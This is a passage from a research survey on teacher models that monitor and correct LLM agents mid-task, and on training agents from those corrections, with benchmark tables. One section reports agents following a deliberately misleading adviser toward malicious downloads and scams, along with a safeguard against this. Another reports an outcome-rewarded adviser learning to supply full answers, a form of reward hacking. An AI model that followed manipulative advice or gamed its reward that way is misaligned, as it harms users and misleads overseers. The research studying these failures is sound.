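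### Judging and advising

Liu and colleagues argue that a model asked both to diagnose a run and to correct it has an incentive to find a problem, so it may invent one and disrupt a run that was going well. LivePlan therefore uses rules to determine whether something is wrong and uses the model only to give advice. Agent KB's teacher prompts, by contrast, encourage the model to invent problems because they assume that the run has failed.

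The comparison with the periodic advisor doesn't isolate this idea. Removing the rules also increases how often the agent gets advice, from 1.5 to 7.4 times per run for MiniMax-M2.5, and stops the teacher from blocking actions. The periodic advisor also had to give advice at every check, even if the run was healthy. A fair test would let a single model do both jobs, with the same powers as LivePlan and the option to give no advice.

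LivePlan's rules aren't very selective either. LivePlan called its advisor in 83% to 94% of runs on SWE-bench Pro, so most successful runs must have received advice too.

### One plan before the first edit

Rules can detect only problems that disrupt the pattern of a run. The agent in the Django username example works in the right order without looping, so LivePlan would probably let it finish with half of the bug unfixed.

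*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports that a coding agent with LivePlan attached failed 152 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, and that LivePlan gave no advice in 35 of those failures. The agent had changed the wrong code, written a faulty fix or repaired only part of the bug.

*PAUSE* (Patel, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by having the teacher step in exactly once, when the agent first tries to edit the project's source code, instead of waiting for signs of trouble. In 500 recorded runs, agents typically reached this point after 60% of their actions, most of which they had spent exploring the code and running commands. By then the teacher has evidence to work with, and the agent hasn't yet built anything on a wrong fix.

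PAUSE blocks the edit and sends the bug report and the record so far to a planner model, which has no tools. The planner identifies the likely cause, which code to change and how. PAUSE adds this plan to the agent's conversation, and the agent continues without further interruption.

Patel and colleagues compared PAUSE with LivePlan and the SICA overseer on SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks, and SWE-bench Multilingual, which has 300. Qwen3-Coder-30B was the agent and GPT-5.6 Sol was the teacher.

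| Method | Verified, solved | Verified, teacher's cost | Multilingual, solved | Multilingual, teacher's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 251 | none | 85 | none |
| LivePlan | 309 | \$26.10 | 118 | \$16.41 |
| SICA overseer | 338 | \$231.71 | 133 | \$159.63 |
| PAUSE | 325 | \$26.13 | 129 | \$23.68 |

All three teachers helped, and LivePlan's gains of 11.6 and 11.0 points are close to those its own developers reported. On both benchmarks, the differences between PAUSE and the other two could be due to chance. The difference in cost is much clearer. The SICA overseer cost about seven to nine times as much as PAUSE, and the agent it supervised used about twice as many tokens. Frequent checking by a model can work well, but it is expensive and may complete only a few more tasks than PAUSE, or none.

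Patel and colleagues also tested timing directly. They restored failed runs to different points, added a new plan from GPT-5.6 Sol and let the agent continue. The agent solved 56 of the 161 failed runs when it restarted from its last recorded reasoning before the first edit, 43 when it restarted after 20% of its actions, and 50 when it restarted after 90%. None of the alternatives gave significantly different results from PAUSE's usual restart point, though the lower result at 20% fits Anthropic's finding that a teacher has little information to work with when it advises very early.

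The choice of planner mattered more than the timing. The agent was restarted from the usual point in 223 failed runs. It recovered 79 of them with a plan from GPT-5.6 Sol, 31 with a plan from Gemini 3.8 Flash, 12 with a plan from its own model, and 9 with no plan.

If an agent changes the code through the command line instead of the editing tool, PAUSE's trigger doesn't detect the change and the planner never steps in. Patel and colleagues think this may be why PAUSE added only 6.0 points in Pi, another agent framework, compared with 14.8 in SWE-agent and 16.8 in OpenHands.

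### Changing the interval during the run

Wang and colleagues tested whether there is a best interval between checks. They split SWE-bench Lite into 145 tasks that a GPT-5-mini agent had solved alone and 155 that it had failed, then had GPT-5.2 check new runs every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps. The agent solved 23.9% of the previously failed tasks with checks every 3 steps, but only 14.2% with checks every 15. It solved at least 88% of the previously solved tasks at every interval. Frequent checks helped failing runs and mostly added cost to runs that were going well, but it isn't known in advance which kind a run will be.

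Cadence adjusts the interval between checks during the run. A second model first checks the run after five steps, reading the recent steps and the action the agent is about to take. If the run is broadly on track, Cadence allows the action, adds advice and makes the next interval two steps longer, up to 20. If the agent is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the action, has the agent try again with the advice, and resets the interval to five steps.

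These are the main results on SWE-bench Lite, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agent and GPT-5.2 as the teacher. The agent ran in mini-swe-agent, a bare framework where it works only through the command line.

| Method | Tasks solved | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 17.00% | 1.42 million |
| LivePlan | 26.67% | 1.47 million |
| Advice every 5 steps | 34.00% | 1.75 million |
| Cadence | 42.33% | 1.03 million |
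| Cadence, but with checks every 5 steps | 42.00% | 1.20 million |
| Cadence, but with checks every 3 steps | 45.67% | 1.18 million |

Cadence, which has one model judge the run and give advice in a single call, solved 47 more tasks than LivePlan. Even plain advice every five steps beat LivePlan in that comparison. These results are evidence against the idea that a teacher needs a separate judge, although command lines are hard for LivePlan's rules to classify. In Moatless, a framework with clearly defined tools, LivePlan did better than plain advice at any interval. Cadence led LivePlan there by 39.67% to 35.33%, which could be chance. The SICA overseer, which also judges and advises, solved more tasks than LivePlan in Patel and colleagues' tests. The main advantage of LivePlan's rules seems to be that they run in milliseconds and need no model.

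As with LivePlan, the strongest agent gained the least. Cadence added 25.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 15.0 for Qwen3-Coder-480B and 4.7 for GPT-5-mini, which solved 48.3% of tasks alone. These gains equal 31%, 24% and 9% of the tasks each agent had failed, so having fewer failures to fix doesn't explain GPT-5-mini's smaller gain. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-5-mini finished in about 27 steps, less than half as many as Qwen3-Coder, so Cadence had fewer chances to intervene.

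Cadence's changing interval contributed very little to its score. With checks every five steps, the same teacher solved 126 tasks instead of 127, though it used 17% more tokens. The teacher's ability to replace an action mattered much more. When Wang and colleagues kept the changing interval but let the teacher only give advice, the share of tasks solved fell from 42.33% to 35.00%.

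## What form the correction takes and whether the agent follows it

Cadence solved more tasks when its teacher could discard the agent's action than when the teacher could only give advice. But giving the teacher this power also means the agent can't reject a wrong correction.

In the invented payments example, the agent is about to email the customer a total of €4,180, although a note it hasn't opened gives the amounts in dollars. The table shows five ways to correct this, starting with the one that leaves the agent most in control.

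| Form | What the agent sees next | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | "Check your assumptions before you send anything." | The agent reruns its script, gets 4,180 again and sends the email. |
| Specific hint | "Open the note beside the amounts. It may give the currency." | The agent opens the note and replaces the euro sign with a dollar sign, but doesn't convert the total. |
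| New plan | A list of steps: convert the payments, add them up, email the total | The plan gives the currency as pounds, and the agent faithfully converts from pounds. |
| Replaced action | The text of the note, because the teacher opened it instead of letting the agent send the email | The agent reads the note and sends the same email one step later. |
| Rollback | The list of payments, with no record of the later steps | The agent makes the same assumption again. If it has already sent the email, a rollback can't recall it. |

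Many systems combine these forms, for instance by blocking an action and explaining why.

A general warning takes little effort to write because the same text can be used for every task, but it can easily be wrong for a particular task. *Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent whose monitor warned it whenever the page stopped changing. On one task, the warning stopped the agent from repeating searches. On another, the agent got the same warning while selecting product options, because selecting them didn't change the page. It left the page, lost its selections and bought the item without them.

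Specific hints help an agent more than generic ones. Cuadron and Gupta's agents repaired more of their mistakes when the message named the failing test. In LivePlan, fewer runs recovered after ready-made messages than after advice written for the problem.

Hints can still be too vague to use. Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Steer, Don't Solve*, trained a small critic to imitate the advice that Claude Opus 4.6 gave to coding agents. Another model reviewed a sample of the advice and rated 67% of Opus's as both correct and specific, compared with 29% of the small critic's. A further 53% of the small critic's advice pointed in the right direction but didn't make clear what to do, and 18% was wrong.

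A plan can be as specific as a hint, but an error in the plan affects more steps. In SAGE, a plan to edit a nonexistent file wasted the agent's first ten steps. Liu and colleagues designed LivePlan's advisor to recommend only the next step, partly to avoid constraining the agent too much.

### Good advice ignored and bad advice followed

*Feedback Friction* (2025) shows that language models don't always make full use of feedback. It rules out several explanations, including the model's confidence and its familiarity with the data. Changing how the model sampled its answers helped only a little.

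It is also hard to tell whether a model followed advice or would have made the same change anyway. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a larger and a smaller model revised 2,000 flawed responses. The larger model fixed the problem in 95.6% of cases with feedback and 86.3% without it. For the smaller model, the figures were 77.9% and 42.7%. Both papers tested how models revise answers, so the rates may differ for agents mid-task.

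With agents, the bigger danger may be too much trust in the adviser. *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky et al., 2026) tested six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.5, on three kinds of task. The agent had to find a safe download among malicious websites, pick the best of several online listings without falling for a scam, or choose the one code change that fixed a security flaw. GPT-5 acted as the adviser, with access to the right answer and instructions either to help or to mislead.

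Without advice, the agents succeeded about 71% of the time. Helpful advice raised this by 19.9 percentage points, and misleading advice lowered it by 40.6. But when Robinson and colleagues asked the agents to rate the recommended action from −1 to 1, misleading recommendations averaged −0.47 and helpful ones 0.54. The agents could often recognize bad advice when asked to evaluate it, but followed it when not asked. The study used only 24 tasks. Also, a deliberately misleading adviser that has the correct answer is probably more dangerous than a teacher that makes unintentional mistakes.

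Telling the agent that the advice might be manipulative recovered 18.1 of the points lost to misleading advice, but lowered performance by 15.6 points when the advice was helpful.

Robinson and colleagues also built a more elaborate safeguard. It prompts the agent's model, in separate contexts, for the action the adviser recommends, a rating $v$ of how good that action would be, and the action the agent would take without advice. If the two actions differ, the agent follows the adviser only when $\lambda > \tau$, where $\tau$ is the agent's usual success rate on such tasks and $\lambda$ is an estimate of how useful the adviser is. This estimate starts at 0.5 and changes with each rating $v$.

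After the first rating, the formula sets $\lambda$ to $0.5 + 0.25\,v|v|$. With $\tau = 0.7$, the agent would therefore need to rate the advice at about 0.9 or higher before following it. Two of the three kinds of task involve only one decision, so the agent would rarely follow advice it disagreed with. The results fit this, as the safeguard removed most of the harm from misleading advice and most of the benefit from helpful advice. With the safeguard, agents scored about 4 points below their unadvised level when the adviser misled them and about 3 points above it when the adviser helped.

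Agents also follow bad advice that isn't meant to mislead them. *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) describes a customer service agent handling a bicycle return. The agent had found that the customer paid with a Mastercard, but an untrained critic told it to refund a Visa card. It tried the Visa, the system rejected the return, and the agent passed the customer to a human. In another case, an agent had already found the paper it was looking for when the critic told it to check an author's connection to Stanford. The agent spent the rest of its budget on this and never submitted a valid title.

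### Sentry's hard and soft repairs

Sentry, the system that Ji and colleagues built, uses a different form of correction depending on the type of failure. It distinguishes three types:

- Invalid actions, which the environment can't execute, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist.
- Stalled progress. The agent repeats itself, plans without acting, keeps searching when it already has enough information, or stops at the wrong time.
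- Faulty reasoning. The agent makes claims that no observation supports, drifts from the task, or acts against its own reasoning.

The procedure has four steps:

1. Sentry checks whether the environment can execute the agent's next action. If not, it makes a "hard repair": the agent sees the invalid action, the error and the required format, and must reply with only a corrected action. The agent still chooses what to do.
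2. If the action is valid, a detector reads the last five steps and looks for stalled progress or faulty reasoning.
3. If it finds either, Sentry makes a "soft repair". It sends the agent a message with the diagnosis, the evidence, general advice and up to five lessons from earlier recoveries from similar failures.
4. After ten more steps, a verifier judges whether the failure has stopped and the agent is making progress again. The verifier doesn't see the task score. If the verdict is positive, Sentry stores a new lesson.

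In the main experiments, Qwen3.5-9B served as the agent, the detector and the verifier, so Sentry's gains didn't come from a stronger model.

Sentry detected 939 failures across four benchmarks, and 81.7% of them were counted as recovered. The recovery rate was 92.6% for invalid actions, 70.2% for faulty reasoning and 64.0% for stalled progress. It was lowest for stalled coding agents, at 34.0% on SWE-bench Lite.

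These rates use different definitions of recovery. An invalid action counts as recovered once the environment accepts the agent's replacement, even if the replacement is a poor choice. Judging from the rates, invalid actions made up between 51% and 62% of all failures, so this easy test raises the overall recovery rate considerably. For the other two types, Sentry's own verifier decided whether the agent had recovered. When two members of the research team reviewed 99 soft repairs, their judgments matched the verifier's for 81.8% of them.

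Ji and colleagues provide better evidence with a controlled comparison. They took 200 points where Sentry made a soft repair and continued the run from each point twice, once with Sentry's message and once without. Neither continuation received any further help.

| Outcome | With the message | Without the message |
|---|---|---|
| Recovered within ten steps | 121 (60.5%) | 67 (33.5%) |
| Recovered only in this continuation | 66 | 12 |
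| Higher final score | 74 | 25 |

The final score was the same in the other 101 pairs, about half of the total. A third of the runs recovered without help, so Sentry's recovery rates overstate the effect of its messages. But the final scores don't depend on the verifier, and a split of 74 to 25 is far too uneven to be chance, so the soft repairs did help.

With Sentry, the agent also solved 15 of 50 tasks on SWE-bench Lite instead of 10. On WebShop, a simulated store that gives partial credit for products that roughly match the request, its average score rose from 0.170 to 0.468. Much of the WebShop gain came from getting the agent to buy anything at all. It made a purchase in 79 of 100 tasks, up from 23, but the number of perfect purchases rose only from 6 to 14. Several of the stored lessons are instructions to stop searching and buy.

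Correct advice can do harm when the problem it addresses isn't present. In tests by Ji and colleagues, an agent with a fixed set of lessons scored 0.364 on WebShop when Sentry showed it relevant ones only after a failure, but 0.296 when it could also see the entire set throughout the task. In another test, Sentry sent advice at every scheduled check, whether or not anything was wrong, and the agent scored 0.136, less than it did alone.

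### Four kinds of help, tested at every step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, compared four kinds of help under the same conditions. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, WebShop and AppWorld, where the agent writes code to operate simulated apps. They then returned to every step of each run except the last, gave the agent one kind of help and let it finish, which produced about 82,000 continuations.

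The effect of help of kind $m$ at step $t$ of a run $\tau$ is the change in the final score,

$$\Delta_m(\tau,t) = S(\tau^{m,t}) - S(\tau),$$

where $\tau^{m,t}$ is the run with help. If the original run was successful, this can only be zero or negative. On AppWorld, help at a random step lowered the score of successful runs by an average of up to 0.14 for Gemma and 0.32 for Qwen, on a scale from 0 to 1.

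Li and colleagues used these results to train VoS, a program that decides whether and when to help. It works as follows:

1. At each step, VoS calculates 14 measures of the agent's uncertainty, such as how probable the model considered its own words.
2. From these and the step number, it predicts $\Delta_m$, with a separate predictor for each kind of help.
3. It helps only if the prediction exceeds a threshold, which Li and colleagues set so that VoS would interrupt no more than a chosen share of the successful training runs, between 5% and 30%.
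4. VoS can step in during the run, or wait until it ends and roll back to the most promising step.

The table gives the gains for Gemma in percentage points, first with a rollback after the run and then with help during it. In the last row, VoS selected the kind of help with the highest predicted value at each step.

| Kind of help | What the agent receives | AppWorld | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
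| Reflection | Its own model's account of what is still missing, and an instruction to reflect before every later action | 0.8 / 1.0 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 2.6 / 0.2 |
| Critic | A critique based on checks in a copy of the environment, and a corrected next action | 2.2 / 0.2 | 5.6 / 2.7 | 5.1 / 4.2 |
| Stronger model | One action, which it must execute unchanged | 1.9 / 1.5 | 5.5 / 3.1 | 4.6 / 3.7 |
| Guidance from memory | A diagnosis, up to three next actions, and a note on mistakes from earlier runs | 4.5 / 4.6 | 10.7 / 8.1 | 5.5 / 5.8 |
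| VoS chooses | Any of the above | 3.5 / 4.9 | 9.2 / 7.4 | 4.7 / 5.5 |

Guidance from memory beat replacing the agent's action on all three benchmarks. The guidance also included information from earlier failures that the other kinds of help lacked, so this result doesn't prove that advice is better than control. Letting VoS choose among the four kinds of help generally did no better than always using guidance from memory.

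The best moment to step in also depended on the kind of help. Li and colleagues ranked the steps of a failed run by how much help at each step would improve the result, and the rankings for different kinds of help correlated only weakly (0.02 to 0.19). Help tended to be most useful in the middle of a run, while the first error, as judged in hindsight, usually came in the last third. The step where a teacher finds the error is therefore not necessarily the best place to intervene.

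With guidance from memory, VoS raised the score in all 12 combinations of agent, benchmark and timing, by an average of 7.8 points. Nearly half of the total gain came from the two combinations with Qwen on ALFWorld, and the other ten gained an average of 4.9 points. On AppWorld, Qwen gained only about one point, but it would have lost 9.9 points if it had been helped in every run.

Li and colleagues rolled runs back without adding a message to measure how much of the gain came from the rollback itself. On ALFWorld, the rollback alone accounted for about half of Gemma's 10.7-point gain and a third of Qwen's 25.9-point gain. On AppWorld it didn't help, so the whole gain there came from the message.

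### Advisers trained on the agent's success

The best way to phrase advice may be hard to specify in advance, but an adviser can learn it from results. Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, did this with reinforcement learning. A small model writes several pieces of advice for a task, and a second model, whose weights stay fixed, attempts the task with each. The score $R_i$ of attempt $i$ becomes the reward for that piece of advice. Training then makes advice more or less likely according to how it compares with the rest of its group,

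$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the group's mean and standard deviation. This requires no labeled errors or examples of good advice, and no access to the weights of the model that carries out the task.

In one experiment, the adviser gave a coding agent advice every five steps, and the reward was higher when the agent fixed a bug in fewer steps. Gemini 2.5 Flash alone fixed 61.2% of the bugs in an average of 19.1 steps. With an untrained adviser, it averaged 13.7 steps but fixed only 52.6%. With the trained adviser, it averaged 14.4 steps and again fixed 61.2%. On tax calculations, GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.8% alone, 52.0% with an untrained adviser and 76.8% with a trained one.

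Training also changed the form of the advice. For one bug, the untrained adviser wrote a multi-part plan that included a guess at the fix. After training, it gave a single command that searched the code for the word "statistics". A reward for finishing quickly naturally favors such concrete commands, which Gandhi and colleagues' approach forbids.

The trained advisers also helped models they hadn't trained with. The tax adviser raised GPT-5.2's score from 67.2% to 85.6%, though the test had only 25 tax profiles. The coding adviser reduced Gemini 3 Pro's average number of steps by 17%, from 31.7 to 26.3. (The paper's abstract gives 24.6%, which is the reduction for Gemini 2.5 Flash.) The benefit was smaller when the new model already had the knowledge. An adviser for translating Kalamang, a language with very few speakers, raised GPT-4o mini's score from 33.1 to 45.8, but GPT-5's only from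 46.2 to 47.8.

Polezhaev and colleagues trained an adviser to correct runs in progress. They paused the agent at a random step, had the adviser write 16 comments, and let the agent continue from the same point with each. The reward was 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. Since all 16 continuations started from the same state, any consistent difference in their results came from the advice.

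They tested the adviser on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from two to four passages. They let agents ask for advice up to three times and urged them to ask in the prompt. Asawa and colleagues had found that leading models rarely asked for help when the choice was theirs. The table gives the percentage of questions the agent answered correctly when it searched 20 supplied passages.

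| Agent | Alone | Untrained Qwen3-4B adviser | Untrained Kimi K3 adviser | Trained Qwen3-4B adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (used in training) | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

The small trained adviser helped every agent, including Kimi K3, a far more capable model. Kimi K3 did worse when it advised itself. So a weaker model can be a useful teacher if it has learned what kind of advice works. Some of the gain may come from better use of tokens, since the agents could process only 8,192 per question. In a separate test on web research, Qwen3.8-27B benefited most from advice to stop searching and answer with the evidence it had.

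The benefit carried over less reliably to other settings. When the agents searched Wikipedia instead, an adviser trained for that setting added 0.8 to 6.2 points for the three agents it hadn't trained with. The same adviser raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate on retail customer service from 50.3% to 58.1%. But the adviser trained on supplied passages lowered Qwen3.8-27B's score on web research from 48.8% to 44.5%.

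Rewarding only the final result can also teach the adviser to do the task itself. When Polezhaev and colleagues trained an adviser on math problems, it began to supply complete solutions after a few hundred training steps. Supplying a correct solution earns the adviser the maximum reward if the agent always copies it. This is harder on tasks that require the agent to gather information, but it can still happen. On web research, the adviser sometimes told the agent exactly what answer to return.

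## Training a model on its teacher's corrections

A correction given during a run helps only that run, so the agent can make the same mistake on the next task. Developers can also collect the corrections and train the agent on them, changing its own weights rather than an adviser's, so that it no longer needs a teacher at run time.

### Why expert runs are not enough

The simplest way to learn from a stronger model is behavior cloning, which records the stronger model's runs and trains the student model to reproduce each action. But a competent model rarely makes mistakes, so its runs contain few examples of recovering from them. When the student makes a mistake, it ends up in states that its training never covered. Researchers call this mismatch covariate shift.

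Suppose a cloned student makes an error on 1% of steps while it is in familiar states, and gets every step wrong after its first error. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the expected number of wrong steps in a run of $T$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\epsilon)^t\right],$$

which is 10.9 for 50 steps and 37.2 for 100. A student that recovered immediately from every error would average 0.5 and 1. Doubling the length of the run doubles the second student's errors but more than triples the first's.

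Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the general result in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let $J(\pi)$ be the total cost of a $T$-step run under policy $\pi$, with a cost of at most 1 per step, and let $\pi^*$ be the expert. If the student's error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states the expert visits, then $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$. If its error rate is $\epsilon$ on the states it reaches itself, then $J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterward. $u$ is small when the expert can repair any mistake in a few steps, but it can be as large as $T$ when mistakes are irreversible, in which case the two bounds are equal.

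Their algorithm, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), therefore trains the student on its own states:

1. Train a first student on the expert's runs.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches. The expert may take some of the actions, but fewer in each round.
3. Ask the expert what it would have done in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new student on everything.
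5. Repeat, and keep the student that does best on a separate set of tasks.

In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a student cloned from a human driver kept falling off the track no matter how many laps it learned from, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, it no longer fell off. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned student got stuck against obstacles because the expert always jumped well before reaching one, so its runs never showed how to get unstuck.

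LLM agents also drift away from the teacher they learned to imitate. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied coding agents that had already learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's runs. They converted each run's history into embeddings and measured how far the students' histories were from Claude's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose steeply until turn 30 and then rose more slowly.

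*PivotOPD* (He, Chang et al., 2026) tested whether such mistakes can be repaired. It used ALFWorld, where a program can calculate the shortest solution from any state. Of Qwen3-8B's 111 failed runs, 72 contained an action that took the agent farther from its goal or made the task impossible. When these runs were replayed from the first such action, the agent succeeded 8% of the time without help, 59% when the program supplied the right action, and 58% when the mistake was left in place and the program supplied the next two actions. Most of these mistakes could therefore be repaired, and the agent failed because it didn't know how.

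### LEAP

DAgger needs an expert that can correct the student from any state, which is often harder than doing the task. If the student has put the wrong object in the microwave, the expert must first think of taking it out. *Better Than Your Teacher* (Choudhury and Sodhi, 2024) makes this easier by giving the teacher privileged information. The expert in the Mario experiment had a similar advantage, since it could read the game's internal state and simulate what would happen next.

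Their method, LEAP, works as follows:

1. Fine-tune the student on a set of demonstrations.
2. Let it attempt the training tasks, writing a reason and an action at each step.
3. Look up the hidden state for each step. In ALFWorld this includes the locations of the objects and the best actions. In WebShop it includes a product that meets the request, and in InterCode Bash, a set of command-line tasks, it is the correct command.
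4. Give the teacher the failed runs and the hidden state. Where a step needs correction, the teacher writes a better reason and action, under instructions not to reveal what it knows.
5. Add the corrections to the training data, fine-tune the student again and repeat.

In one ALFWorld run, the student searched every drawer for a phone. The teacher had information showing which desk the phone was on, but wrote only that phones are often found on desks, so it would be quicker to look there first. After training, the student applied the same idea when looking for a watch. It went to the side table and then the dresser instead of checking the shelves one at a time.

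With GPT-4o as the teacher, Llama-3-8B solved 65.7% of 134 ALFWorld tasks in unfamiliar surroundings after plain imitation. It solved 91.0% after one round of LEAP, 83.6% after two, and 91.8% after three. The imitation baseline used only the initial demonstrations, so some of the gain may come simply from having more training data.

Choudhury and Sodhi also tried training the student to prefer the teacher's correction to its own action, but this worked less well than training it to copy the correction. On tasks in familiar surroundings, one round of copying raised the success rate from 68.6% to 96.4%, while DPO, a standard preference method, raised it to 74.3%.

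### Corrections the student can act on

In the invented payments example, a teacher given the answer could tell the student to convert the amounts from dollars. That is correct, but a student trained on it would learn to convert currencies without checking. "Open the note beside the amounts" is a better correction for training because the student could have produced it from the information it had. Choudhury and Sodhi call such a correction realizable.

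They express the trade-off as a lower bound on the student's reward:

$$R_{\text{student}} \ge R_{\text{teacher}} - H\,(g + \gamma_N)$$

Here $R$ is the average reward per step, and the teacher earns its reward using its privileged information. The realizability gap $g$ is the average difference between the teacher's actions and those of the best policy that can't see the hidden state. $H$ reflects how hard it is to recover from a wrong action, and $\gamma_N$ shrinks as the number of rounds $N$ grows. Using more of the hidden state raises the teacher's reward but widens the gap.

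To test this, Choudhury and Sodhi wrote five prompts, each encouraging the teacher to use more of the hidden state than the last, and trained a student with each for one round. The most cautious teacher's student solved 73.1% of ALFWorld tasks. The middle teacher, which pointed out that kettles are likely to be on stove burners, had a student that solved 91%. The most revealing teacher gave the correct actions but cited the hidden state as its reason. Its student solved only 5.2%, far fewer than after plain imitation, presumably because it had learned to act on locations it had no way of knowing.

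Later work reached similar conclusions. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of methods in which a model teaches itself, attributes the harm to the kind of privileged information the teacher receives, not to self-teaching itself. In *DOPD* (2026), students did worse when the teacher received the final answer than when the teacher received no extra information. They did best when the teacher received an outline of the steps without the detailed working. But the kind of information doesn't explain every failure. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), OLMo-3-7B-Think got worse with every variant of the teacher's answer.

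LEAP also depends on the teacher not revealing its privileged information. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that a prompt instructing a model never to mention its hints didn't work. When He and colleagues give a model a hint and have it write examples of recovery, they discard any that refer to the hint.

### Training on the earliest error

In *From Correction to Mastery*, Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2025) limited how much the teacher corrects. Their method, SCoRe, begins with some plain imitation, then has the student attempt new tasks alone. If the student's answer is wrong, the teacher replaces only the first faulty step, and the student continues from there. The teacher can do this up to five times per task, though most tasks needed only one correction. If the student eventually succeeds, SCoRe keeps the run as a training example, which should be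 within the student's ability because the student wrote most of it.

A second stage uses reinforcement learning. The student restarts just before its original error and gets a large reward for a correct final answer. If the answer is wrong, it can still earn a bonus for reproducing the teacher's correction or a smaller one for avoiding the original error.

With Qwen2.5-72B as its teacher, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 42.5 on eight sets of math and factual questions after plain imitation, 45.8 after training on corrected runs, and 50.8 after SCoRe's reinforcement learning. Training on corrected runs accounts for less than half of the gain over plain imitation. GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that doesn't use corrections, reached 48.4. Lyu and colleagues write that SCoRe beats GRPO by 6.3 points, but the scores in their table differ by only 2.4.

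PivotOPD also concentrates on a few turns. The teacher reads each run with its outcome, picks the turns where the student may have gone wrong and names a better action for each. It also names actions for the next turn or two, so the student learns to recover from the mistake as well as avoid it. A copy of the student sees the named action as a hint and works out reasoning that leads to it. The student then trains to behave the same way without the hint. Qwen3-1.7B reached 73.7% on ALFWorld with this method, compared with 68.2% for the best of 13 other training methods.

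### Runs that the student and teacher share

The teacher can also take over part of the run. Lauffer and colleagues had a student begin a coding task and an expert model take over at a random turn among the first 30. They kept runs whose code passed the tests and trained the student only on the expert's part. Their larger, 32-billion-parameter student initially solved 31.2% of SWE-bench Verified. Training it on 3,000 complete runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised this to 36.0%. Training it instead on 961 shared runs and 961 complete ones raised it to 39.0%.

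*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, May 2026) applies DAgger with few changes. At each turn, either the student or the teacher is chosen at random to act, and the teacher is chosen less often as the rounds go on. The teacher records what it would do at every turn, even when the student acts, and the student trains on those answers. The table gives the percentage of 466 SWE-bench Verified tasks solved, with Qwen3-Coder-30B as the teacher.

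| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2 | 7.7 |
| Plain imitation | 22.9 | 23.4 |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5 | 27.3 |
| Student and teacher alternate at random | 27.3 | 29.8 |

The alternating runs added about 20 solved tasks for the smaller student and 30 for the larger one. Plain imitation had already raised the share of tasks for which the smaller student submitted work from 52% to 98%. Alternating runs left that share unchanged, so their extra gain must come from better code. They also kept the student closer to its teacher. With plain imitation, the difference between the two models' choices in the student's own runs shrank and then grew again as training continued, while with alternating runs it stayed low and ended about 20% smaller.

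These comparisons leave out the cost of the teacher, which has to answer at every turn in Li and colleagues' method. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), first published in July, accounts for that cost. After an initial round of plain imitation, the student attempts a task, the teacher takes over at a random turn for a few steps, and the student trains on those steps. The same money could instead be spent on additional complete demonstrations. The table compares the method with the best result from plain imitation, with 95% confidence intervals.

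| Benchmark | Teacher steps | Gain in points | Saving in teacher cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 2 | 0.50 (0.14 to 0.86) | 20% |
| OpenThoughts-TB-Dev (command-line tasks) | 3 | 5.43 (0.43 to 10.41) | 83% |
| ALFWorld | until the task ends | 1.12 (−1.49 to 3.82) | 5% |

The gain is clear on two of the three benchmarks but very small on one of them. The saving may therefore be a more dependable benefit than the gain when the baseline can buy more demonstrations. A single teacher step was often too little. On the command-line tasks, three steps beat one by 7.8 points (interval 0.6 to 15.0), perhaps because one step rarely shows how to recover from a mistake.

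### ESI: corrections for a robot

In *ESI*, published in November 2026, Cai, Wang and colleagues extended the idea to a simulated two-armed robot. The teacher is GPT-6 Astra, and the student is $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into arm movements.

1. The teacher chooses a small goal, such as "Left arm: Grasp red block".
2. The student proposes a short sequence of movements.
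3. The teacher accepts a useful part of the sequence, edits it or replaces it with movements of its own.
4. After each round of 200 attempts, a language model labels which movements worked. The student trains on those, including useful ones from failed attempts.

Without such training, the student often undid a correction as soon as it regained control. The training examples therefore include both the teacher's correction and a successful continuation after control returns to the student.

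After three rounds, the success rate on ten tasks rose from 29.7% to 49.4%, and the teacher intervened 41% less often. ESI completed 55 cases that the original pair had failed, but failed 18 that the pair had completed. The success rate on one task, placing pens in a holder, fell from 35% to 5%.

The final system also had better prompts and a standard list of skills. To separate these effects, Cai and colleagues undid one change at a time and tested the system on 100 cases. Success fell from 52% to 29% with the student's original weights, to 41% with the original prompts, and to 50% without the standard skill descriptions. Training the student therefore seems to have mattered most.

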